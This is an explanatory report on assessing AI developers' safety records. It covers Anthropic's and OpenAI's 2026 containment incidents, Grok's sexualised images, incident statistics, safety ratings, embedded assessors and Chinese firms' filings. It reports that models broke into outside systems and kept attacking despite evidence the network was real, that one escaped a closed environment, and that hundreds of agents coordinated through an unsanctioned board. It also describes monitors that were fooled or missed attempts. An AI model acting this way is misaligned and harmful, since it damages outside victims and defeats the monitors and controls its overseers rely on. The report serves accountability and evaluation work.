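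Publishing one week after starting a review is fast, but the incidents were old. The earliest of the three dated from April. The first search missed a fourth, from January, which Anthropic found in August while gathering records for METR, the evaluation nonprofit. The two victims Anthropic could reach in July hadn't noticed anything, so the attacks might have stayed unknown if OpenAI hadn't disclosed its own incident.

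Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, plenty of time for a live monitor to step in, but Anthropic generally checked only a sample of test records afterwards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. In the January incident, the model tried to abort its task, failed, and then broke into outside systems, so it also lacked a reliable way to stop.

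In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulated. It withdrew that judgement in September. Its new assessment found that the models tended to dismiss evidence that the internet was real and were willing to do harm to finish a task.

Experiments supported the change. Staff took the record of the most worrying run, by Claude Mythos 5, edited it to give clearer signs that the network was real, and ran the model again from that point. It kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. They also reran an internal research model that had stopped by itself once it identified its target as real. Anthropic had presented that stop in July as a reason for cautious optimism, but in most of the reruns the model continued its attack.

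The distinction matters to a customer because closing an open connection doesn't change how a model behaves elsewhere. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to conduct a cyberattack. Still, anyone who had read only the July report would have classed the case as a configuration error. An assessor should treat a first explanation as provisional and look for a revised one a few months later.

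Anthropic then added a classifier that blocks an attempted escape, ends the task and alerts a person. It asked outside testers to check before each test that the environment is sealed, and to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of as descriptions that may turn out to be false.

The company also tested whether its corrections work. In a reconstruction of one scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. This is a large improvement, but 30% is still high. The newer models took the action only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the result may not predict what they would do on a real network.

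Anthropic also reported that one of its new safeguards, a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the monitor also accepted the model's argument that nothing was real. The live blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably. Publishing the bad result makes the good one more believable, although both come from the developer. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate independently, with access to staff and to records from outside the period of the incidents. METR's findings could provide grade 3 evidence.

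The incidents also give readers less reason to trust Anthropic's earlier system cards. The company acknowledges that its pre-release audits did not reveal misalignment this severe. Its testers had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

OpenAI's monitoring worked much faster on September 20, when a model in training reached a public chatbot. The model was supposed to answer research questions from a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network filter. Monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes. Stopping the run took about two and a half hours more because the automatic shutdown failed and someone had to do it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

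A month earlier, in August, OpenAI had published a relevant rule. When monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A model that reaches the internet from a closed environment seems to fit that description. If the rule applied, the run lasted about two hours longer than it should have, and the company failed, in the auditors' terms, to operate a well-designed rule.

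The incident also undermined OpenAI's safety case for the run. According to the company's report, quoted in Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the case assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitors would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was wrong, and the second may have been partly wrong. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that a later review found other attempts that the monitors hadn't flagged. Forkast credits its articles to AI "minds", so this finding is worth confirming in OpenAI's own report.

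OpenAI stopped the affected run and then extended the pause to all training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. The pause ended on October 1. The company also abandoned the training run of the model involved and planned a new one with more alignment work.

The halt system that OpenAI described in November has a 35-second limit, but someone still has to give the order. 日本時事新聞 adds that work now also stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. This kind of control failed in September, so customers need evidence that it now works.

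Unannounced drills would be better evidence. OpenAI could publish how many it ran, how often the automatic stop worked, and how much time passed between the first forbidden action and the last output. Even 30 drills without a failure would not rule out a failure rate as high as about 10%.

The September escape was also a recurrence. OpenAI had strengthened the isolation of its research systems after the Hugging Face attack in July, but a model soon escaped through a different gap. In August, an assessor who checked only whether OpenAI had closed the July route would have given its corrective work the top rating.

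An outside inquiry into the July attack shows how much investigators can learn from a company's logs. METR (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unsanctioned message board, and that 700 of the agents joined the attack. METR said its report was much stronger because OpenAI was willing to share broader datasets.

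OpenAI's record on disclosure is mixed. It published its account of the September 20 escape within a week. But in June an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian Medicare statistics portal, and TechSpot reports that the authorities heard about it only in September. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent accessed individual patients' records.

When OpenAI was criticised for another late disclosure, about agents that had hijacked a German wiki forum, it said that neither it nor the wider field had a clear standard for reporting misalignment, according to TechRadar. That is a weak excuse for delay in telling an organisation that an agent has got into its systems, though it is a fair point about strange behaviour that never leaves the laboratory.

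### Sexualised images made with Grok

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X could ask xAI's Grok to undress people in photographs, including children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) gives a figure of at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that figure from a sample.

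The images appeared in public, so people could detect the problem without access to xAI's records. Several controls could have prevented them: safety training, a filter on requests, a filter on finished images, or a release gate that covered an obvious misuse of photo editing. xAI hosted the service, so it could also have switched the feature off at any time.

The company instead acted in steps. X first warned that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. The company then limited Grok's image generation on X to paying subscribers, so fewer people could make such pictures, but anyone who paid still could. In mid-January X announced that it had blocked all users, including subscribers, from using Grok to edit photos of real people to put them in revealing clothing, which was the only step that restricted what the system would produce.

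Regulators had started to act by then. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened an investigation of X in January. It can fine X up to 10% of worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). The European Commission is investigating under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. An EU ban on AI tools that undress people began to apply in early December.

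In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit images still on the platform despite the restrictions. Hosting an old image is a different failure from making a new one. A filter on new requests can't fix it, so a complete correction also has to find and remove what the system has already produced.

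Responsibility for the misuse of models is still in dispute. In July, xAI sued a South Carolina man for allegedly using Grok to create child sexual abuse material, while other plaintiffs were arguing in court that xAI itself was liable (Stanciuc, 2026, *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*). The British MP Jess Asato then asked the High Court to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*). A court could hold a user responsible without finding that the developer's safeguards were adequate.

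On November 23, the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued X and SpaceX, which now owns xAI (Barmann, 2026, *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images*). The states argue that Elon Musk's companies avoided safeguards when they designed and launched Grok (AsiaOne, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images*). They also allege that the companies built Grok's "spicy mode" to produce nudity (Scripps News, 2026, *Lawsuits allege Musk's Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity*). If the states prove this, the companies left out safeguards deliberately.

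Outsiders shouldn't test xAI's corrections by requesting such images, because making them can be a crime. They can ask xAI for the results of authorised tests and ask how long it takes to remove a reported image.

### Why totals mislead

Anthropic disclosed four incidents, and many developers have disclosed none. Critics of incident counts object that they punish the companies that search hardest and publish what they find. The number of published incidents is roughly

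R = N × d × q

where N is the number that happened, d is the share that the company detected, and q is the share of those that it disclosed. Suppose one developer has 10 incidents, detects eight and publishes all eight. Another has 40, detects four and publishes one. A ranking by published incidents would put the second developer well ahead, although it had four times as many.

Such a ranking would also give companies a reason to stop looking for incidents. That would hurt everyone, because one company's disclosure can lead another to check for problems. Anthropic searched its own records only because OpenAI had published. Anthropic has also voluntarily disclosed that its reviewers mistook some warnings about flawed training environments for false alarms, which no outsider could have discovered.

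The objection is right about totals, but incidents can still be used to compare companies. How well a company detects and corrects them is a better measure than the total, because looking harder and responding faster improve its record.

| | Anthropic's tests | OpenAI on September 20 | Grok images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who found it | Anthropic, prompted by a rival's disclosure | OpenAI's monitors | Users and the public |
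| Time to detection | About three to seven months | Within 15 minutes | Visible from the start |
| Response | Stopped all cybersecurity tests on the first day of its review | Stopped the run about two and a half hours after the alert | Added restrictions in steps; explicit images still online in June |
| Evidence for the correction | Its own tests, including some poor results | A stated halt time | An announced block |

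OpenAI did better than Anthropic on detection, while Anthropic has published more evidence about whether its corrections work. The Grok case is the weakest on both measures, though it would count as only one incident.

A developer that reports no incidents should explain how it searched. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic scanned about 481 million records. Software flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

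Finding all four incidents is reassuring, but four is a small sample. If a scan catches each incident independently with probability c, it catches all four with probability c⁴, which is still 5% when c is 0.47. The result is therefore compatible with a scan that misses half of all incidents. Anthropic also knew what the four looked like before it searched. Embedded assessors, who work inside a developer, could test such a scan by planting artificial incidents in the records.

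A fair assessor credits a company for finding and disclosing an incident, but separately records how much damage it did and whether the company could have prevented it with ordinary care. Good disclosure doesn't reduce the harm already done. The victims in Anthropic's case had intruders in their systems, however well Anthropic later wrote about it.

### What subpoenas and lawsuits can add

A voluntary report contains what the company chose to include. Investigators with legal powers can demand the emails, test results and drafts behind it, and can question people under oath. These powers are especially useful for finding out who knew about a problem and when. For example, nobody outside OpenAI knows whether its board's safety committee heard about the warning signs before the Hugging Face attack, and internal messages could show whether it did.

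The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has begun to use these powers. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

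Consumer law lets the FTC compare what a company told the public with what its staff knew. If a developer advertised a safeguard that its own tests had shown to be weak, the test report could help the FTC prove that even a vague claim was deceptive. A subpoena shows only that the FTC is seeking information. Because its investigations are normally confidential, outsiders may see none of this material unless the agency sues or announces a settlement.

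Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, after Florida sued in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) describes claims that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry.

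These are unproven allegations. In a complaint, plaintiffs present only their own side and choose the worst examples they can find. A complaint that quotes a dated internal document can still contain useful evidence, although the quotation may lack context until the other side replies. If the cases proceed, each side can demand documents and testimony from the other, and some of that will probably become public. Zico Kolter's account of two delayed releases at OpenAI became public this way in *Musk v. Altman*.

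How a case ends affects what an outsider can conclude from it. A judgment after a trial may include findings of fact about what the company did. A settlement often includes no admission, but it may impose audits or reports that produce better evidence later. If a judge dismisses a case because the law doesn't cover the harm, the company wins without the court examining its safeguards.

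## Outside ratings, audits and embedded assessors

Lawsuits and investigations involve few companies and can take years. In the meantime, an outsider can use checks that other organisations have carried out. Some of these organisations score the documents a developer publishes, others test its models, and since autumn 2026 a few have worked inside the company.

| Kind of check | Highest usual grade | What it tends to miss |
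|---|---|---|
| Scoring documents | 2 | Whether anyone follows the documents |
| Testing behaviour | 3, or 4 if the tester compares a model with and without a safeguard | How the company makes decisions, and models that only its staff use |
| Access from inside | 3, or 4 if the assessors run such a comparison | Anything the company keeps out of scope |

A rater's independence doesn't improve the evidence underneath, so a point awarded for a developer's own statement is worth no more than the statement.

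### Scoring companies against their White House promises

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from AI companies, on subjects such as red-teaming, the security of model weights and public reporting. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues turned these into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats, and scored all 16 signatories.

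A company got a point only if the researchers found public evidence from the company itself, dated 2024 or earlier. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed on 363 of 480, or 76%. The whole team then settled the rest. Two people answering yes or no by coin flip would agree on about 50%, so 76% suggests that many scores depended on the scorer's judgement. The researchers blame much of the disagreement on the commitments' vague wording.

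Scores ranged from 13.3% for Apple to 83.3% for OpenAI, which met 25 of the 30 criteria. The average was 53.3% (54% in the abstract). Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, with an average of 17% and 11 companies at zero. The paper also gives 22.9% for this area, but that doesn't fit its other figures. Three companies met two of the three criteria and two others can have met only one, for a total of 8 out of 48 possible points, or 17%. The next weakest area, at 34.4%, was rewarding outsiders who report flaws.

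Some points are weaker evidence of good safety practice than others. Companies averaged 92% on watermarking, partly because those that make no audio or image models got full credit. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its work with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers chose to credit helpful steps even when a company also did something that undermined them.

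The signatories had promised to report publicly on only one of the eight commitments. As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, a score of zero on any of the other seven therefore doesn't prove that a signatory broke its promise.

### Scoring the safety frameworks

A later evaluation, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), used a finer scale to compare 12 companies' frameworks with practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk. They used 65 weighted criteria in four areas, each worth a quarter of the total: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the process.

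A framework scores 0% on a criterion if it doesn't mention it, 50% if it gives decent information with important gaps, and 100% if its answer is exemplary. Tentative wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than a commitment such as "we will".

Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. G42, an Abu Dhabi company, scored 24%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. SaferAI disclosed that it had helped G42 write its framework.

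The benchmark is deliberately demanding, so a low percentage doesn't by itself mean a company is careless. But a company that matched the best existing answer to each criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median, so the companies could improve a great deal by copying each other. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit.

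The scores measure what companies promised, and a company can break a detailed promise. xAI committed to sharing evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a model card. The scores also don't show whether a threshold is set at the right level, because a company gets credit for defining one even if it is too high to catch a dangerous model. The evaluation is partly out of date because it covers Anthropic's policy from May 2025, which version 3.0 replaced in February 2026.

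### How silence changes a ranking

Both studies count a practice as absent if the company has not disclosed it. This rule encourages companies to publish and stops them from claiming credit for secret practices, but it can lead to incorrect rankings.

Suppose company A follows 24 of 30 good practices but publishes evidence for only 12, so it scores 40%. Company B follows 15, publishes evidence for all of them and says it doesn't follow the others. B scores 50% and ranks higher, although it follows fewer practices. An outsider knows that B follows 50% of the practices, but can tell only that A follows between 40% and 100%.

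When companies' scores are close, publishing even a little more of what one already does can change their order. Google DeepMind scored 12% on governance, against a median of 20%. If its undocumented governance practices were enough to bring it up to that median, publishing them would add two points to its total and lift it above Meta. The Future of Life Institute's index, which also considers research and model documentation, ranks Google DeepMind above Meta.

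The SaferAI evaluation left out companies without a published framework instead of scoring them zero. Mistral, MiniMax and Zhipu were missing for this reason, although all three had promised in Seoul to publish one. Cohere published a framework and came last, so it can look worse than companies that published nothing.

An assessor can test how much a ranking depends on unanswered items by scoring them all as failures, then all as passes. This gives each company a range of possible scores. If two companies' ranges overlap, the assessor can't tell from the documents which one does better.

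### The Future of Life Institute's index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) draws on documents, safety benchmarks, press reports and a company survey. Its summer edition assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. It uses evidence up to June 3, 2026.

Seven outside experts graded the areas they knew best, and each decided how much weight to give every indicator. The institute averaged their grades. It keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see whether the experts agreed on a C or split between an A and an F.

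| Company | Score out of 4.3 | Overall grade | Safety frameworks | Current harms | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- | D- | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D- | C- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | C- | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | F | No |
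| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | No |

The index's text gives OpenAI a C+ in one place, but 2.28 falls just short of the 2.3 that a C+ requires.

The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also gives the reviewers evidence, and taking part is itself one of the 37 indicators. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the first edition in which it didn't answer the survey. The reviewers also criticised it for Grok's sexualised images, so its fall probably reflects both worse conduct and less disclosure.

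The index attributes the ratings of the Chinese companies Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai largely to China's regulatory environment "rather than independent safety leadership". It also describes leaving extreme risks to the government as "complete passivity".

This is a fair point about leadership, but a control such as a content filter can work even if the company has it only because a regulator demands it. The institute's own summary of Chinese law lists fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover, which may give a company a stronger reason to keep a control running than a voluntary pledge does. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai also each got a C- for current harms, better than Meta's D-, despite their weak documents. That grade covers incidents and military use as well as benchmarks, so it doesn't prove that the legal controls caused the difference.

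If a legally required control and a voluntary one are backed by equal proof, an assessor should give them the same evidence grade. But a company that does only what the law requires may have little protection against risks that the law leaves out. The institute found no binding national rules in China that explicitly addressed frontier risks, such as a model escaping human control.

Mistral had a different objection to the index. It told Axios, in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, that the method penalises open-weight developers, whose customers add the safety controls they need. That argument is reasonable for content filters, but it doesn't explain why Mistral has no published framework, since it could write one for an open-weight model too.

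Axios also notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. This matters less to readers with the same concerns. A hospital choosing a chatbot may care more about privacy, one of the 37 indicators, and would learn little from the overall grade.

### Testing how models behave

The result of a behaviour test doesn't depend on how much the company publishes. In July 2025, CAICT released risk grades for 15 models, in what ChinAI describes as detailed assessments of coding models. Nine were Alibaba's Qwen models, four were Zhipu's GLM models and two were DeepSeek's.

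| CAICT's grade | Number of models |
|---|---|
| Controllable risk | 1 |
| Low risk | 3 |
| Medium risk | 9 |
| High risk | 2 |

CAICT named the three companies but anonymised most of its results. Only four models got one of the two best grades, so at least five of Alibaba's nine must have been medium or high risk, but a customer who uses a particular Qwen model can't tell which grade it got. DeepSeek's two models could have been the safest pair or the most dangerous.

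Percentages for unnamed models have a similar problem. CAICT also reported that an unnamed Chinese model's rate of harmful output rose by 200% when testers tried to induce such output. That could mean a rise from 1% to 3% or from 20% to 60%, and customers would respond to those very differently.

For its 2026 tests, CAICT invited companies to register their models and planned to issue certificates and publicise the results. A certificate could help customers if it names the model, version and test. But a company that expects a bad grade can choose not to register, so the certified models may be better than average. As the industry alliance's secretariat, CAICT also has a reason not to embarrass the members whose models it tests.

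Even without the models' names, CAICT's results show that at least one company had models in different grades, because the 15 models came from only three companies and fell into four grades. The Future of Life Institute's index gives each of those companies a single overall grade. That grade may reflect how a company handles an incident or decides on a release, but it can be a poor guide to the particular model a customer is buying.

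Tests of released models leave out most of a developer's internal work. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on a company's monitors and procedures as much as on the model.

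### METR at Anthropic

Before METR got a permanent place inside a developer, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave the nonprofit access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR stated in the report that, apart from the exceptions it noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Without such a statement, readers can't tell whether the companies removed a trade secret or the main finding.

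In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed little catastrophic risk from automating AI research. METR published its original review, an updated one and an account of the differences, and expected Anthropic to revise its public report accordingly. By comparing the versions, outsiders can see what METR objected to, which they could not learn from a final report that only thanked the reviewer.

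On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues.

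METR publishes its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto a report, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

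METR has already published a finding that caused Anthropic some discomfort. In November it reported that the company was using AI to speed up model development significantly, and some people responded by calling for new regulation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). This finding is better evidence that METR is free to publish than the promise in October is.

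Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank, unlike Anthropic, can't remove its examiners. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argued before the October terms came out that METR had too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. The terms address the risk of a veto, but they don't give METR any legal power to stay or to stop a release.

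### OpenAI's four assessors

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 16, named four organisations, whose assignments were narrower than that promise.

| Assessor | What it examines | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring records |
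| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | Versions of the model, training records and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks; a handful of models, at least one of which only OpenAI's staff use |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Works alongside OpenAI's researchers with Goodfire's own analysis software |

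METR can set its own priorities within the one training run it assesses, which reduces the chance that OpenAI steers it away from a problem. But OpenAI and METR agreed on that run beforehand, so a good result would provide no evidence about other runs.

Assessors have a harder time talking to staff at OpenAI than at Anthropic. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to speak with employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before having a substantive conversation, which could discourage the people with the most to report. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak with others, that this kind of work has no standards yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

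Apollo also can't easily publish what it learns in conversation. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms. Apollo can use information from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

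*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from the nonprofit research lab Transluce, is unusually clear about the lab's restrictions and says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends. Transluce can't publish results about models that only OpenAI uses, even though the most serious recent incidents came from testing and training. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board will receive the unredacted findings. The public will therefore depend on that committee, which had no publicly known staff in September, to act on anything Transluce finds in OpenAI's internal models.

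Transluce will also publish what access it requested and what OpenAI refused. Outsiders can use this to tell whether Transluce found no problems only because its search was too narrow. Finding no deception in 10,000 records, for example, would be much stronger evidence if Transluce had chosen the records than if OpenAI had.

Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI had asked for time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Security researchers often allow this delay so that attackers can't use a flaw before it is fixed. But when a finding is about a committee or a broken promise, a delay protects the company more than the public. A good agreement would set a maximum number of days and let the assessor say when it first reported the problem to the company.

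By early December, most of these arrangements had produced announcements rather than reports. The announcements are grade 2 evidence that the access exists.

### Payment and independence

Transluce and its staff take no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, although OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. This removes one conflict of interest, but an unpaid assessor can still depend on the developer. Transluce would lose access that few competitors have if OpenAI ended the relationship.

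Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. The consulting firm Accenture, another of its evaluators, will test that principle. The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, so a report that frightened customers away could hurt its other work. However, a firm of Accenture's size can survive losing one client more easily than a small nonprofit can. An outsider should ask how much Accenture earns from work involving Anthropic's models and whether the evaluators' pay depends on it.

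METR's weak point is that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, as it has disclosed. It has also disclosed that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit. METR deserves credit for disclosing its ties, but disclosure doesn't remove the conflict. METR could assign people without such ties to each company and have an outsider check the assignments.

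Goodfire's assessment of OpenAI is hard to separate from help, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined. Its work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but an outsider should count it as part of OpenAI's programme until Goodfire publishes an assessment that OpenAI didn't control.

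### Proposals for graded audits

The word "audit" could describe anything from Transluce's six weeks of work to METR's open-ended placement at Anthropic. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" to distinguish such arrangements. They range from a time-limited audit at the lowest level to continuous verification at the highest, which should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. The pilots at OpenAI would probably rank near the bottom of this scale.

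Such a level describes how thorough the audit was, not how safe the company is. A developer could do badly in a very thorough audit and well in a superficial one. If companies advertise only the level, customers may mistake it for a safety rating, as they often do with security certificates.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) organises evaluations around claims instead of levels. A developer states a specific safety claim, the evaluator tries to verify or disprove it, and the public gets a report. For example, Apollo is examining whether models have tried to undermine OpenAI's controls during internal use. The results are easy to understand, but a company could choose claims it knows will be verified, so the evaluator should be able to add its own.

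A useful report would name the claim, the level of scrutiny and the result, such as "monitors cover all internal use; examined for six weeks; false for two tools". Apollo warns that assessments may achieve little if evaluators lack access or developers ignore their findings. Illinois now requires independent audits, but reviewers for the Future of Life Institute cautioned that such laws will matter only if regulators enforce them rigorously.

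### Counting each disclosure once

Several ratings can be based on the same fact. The Future of Life Institute's index uses SaferAI's indicators for safety frameworks and draws on its evidence, although the index's own reviewers assign the grades. A company that does well in both the index and SaferAI's ratings therefore hasn't passed two separate checks. The index also counts a company's signature on the Seoul commitments under information sharing. Under safety frameworks, reviewers gave some credit to companies that had no framework but had signed safety commitments, so one signature can raise two grades.

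An assessor can avoid this by tracing every rating back to the original evidence. Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, who runs its safety policy, is a good example.

| Source | What it rests on | Effect on the evidence grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework describes the officer's role | The framework | Grade 2 |
| Stelling and colleagues score Anthropic 75% for having a risk officer | The same framework | None |
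| The Future of Life Institute's reviewers credit Anthropic for the role | The same framework | None |
| An embedded assessor checks that the officer signed each release decision | Internal records | Would raise it to grade 3 |

The agreement among the first three sources rests on a single paragraph that Anthropic disclosed, so an assessor who averaged them would credit the company three times for the same disclosure.

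When different kinds of check disagree, the one that most directly measures what the reader wants to know should count for more. A customer choosing a Qwen model should give more weight to CAICT's grade for that model, if CAICT publishes it, than to Alibaba Cloud's D- in the index. An investor who wants to know whether Alibaba would delay a dangerous model can learn little from either grade and should ask whether an outside assessor has ever seen the company's release decisions.

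## A worked assessment of Z.ai and MiniMax

Z.ai and MiniMax both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, so the same exchange rules apply to what they disclose. MiniMax's shares began trading on January 9, according to HKEX's *Trading Arrangement Notices*. Each company published a prospectus before listing and its first sustainability report a few months later.

Their businesses are different. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, grew out of a Tsinghua University research group in 2019. By mid-2025 it had more than 8,000 institutional customers for its GLM models, including businesses and public bodies. MiniMax is better known for consumer apps, such as the video generator Hailuo and the companion app Talkie (Xingye in its Chinese version). MiniMax reported an average of about 27.6 million monthly active users in the first nine months of 2025.

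### What the filings can prove

The exchange's reporting code covers subjects such as energy, water, staff turnover, product recalls, complaints and data protection. It has no item on how a company tests an AI model or who can stop a release. Z.ai's *Environmental, Social and Governance Report* (2026) therefore reports that the company used 20,035.5 tonnes of water in 2025, but not how often its content filter blocks a harmless request. A missing number of this kind is weak evidence that the company never measured it.

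Outsiders checked very little of either report. MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) contains its sustainability report, but the auditor, EY, gave an opinion only on the accounts. EY read the other pages for material inconsistencies with the accounts and found nothing to report. Z.ai's report has no assurance statement. Most claims in both reports are therefore grade 1, or grade 2 if they include a checkable detail.

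EY examined MiniMax's research spending closely because it was a large part of the business. It sampled contracts and payroll records and asked cloud companies to confirm what MiniMax had paid them. The 2025 total of $252.8 million is therefore well supported, but MiniMax doesn't disclose how much of it went to safety.

In its prospectus, MiniMax warned investors that its security practices might not prevent improper access to data, that it couldn't guarantee it would catch all prohibited content, and that advanced AI could develop unexpected abilities, such as deception. Readers shouldn't confuse these warnings about risk with statements about controls. Almost any developer could write the same warnings, so they don't show that MiniMax's controls are worse than anyone else's.

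Two of its warnings are more useful because they describe actual events. In September 2025, Disney, Universal, Warner Bros. Discovery and others sued MiniMax over videos and images of their characters made with Hailuo. MiniMax put the worst case at $75 million, the legal maximum of $150,000 for each of about 500 works. Apple also removed Talkie from its App Store in some countries for about two months from December 2024.

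The studios' unproven claims concern both MiniMax's choice of training data and its filtering of output. The intellectual-property section of MiniMax's sustainability report is mostly about protecting the company's own patents, trademarks and copyrights, and it omits the lawsuit. Anyone who read only that report would have missed the best-documented challenge to MiniMax's content controls.

### Committees at Z.ai

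Z.ai describes two internal bodies. Its Science and Technology Ethics (Review) Committee reviews a model before development and again before the service launches. A separate committee for security, compliance and technology has a chair, a deputy chair and three sub-committees for information security, data security and personal information. Z.ai also lists written policies for monitoring algorithms, updating them and retiring models. A customer can ask for each policy by name.

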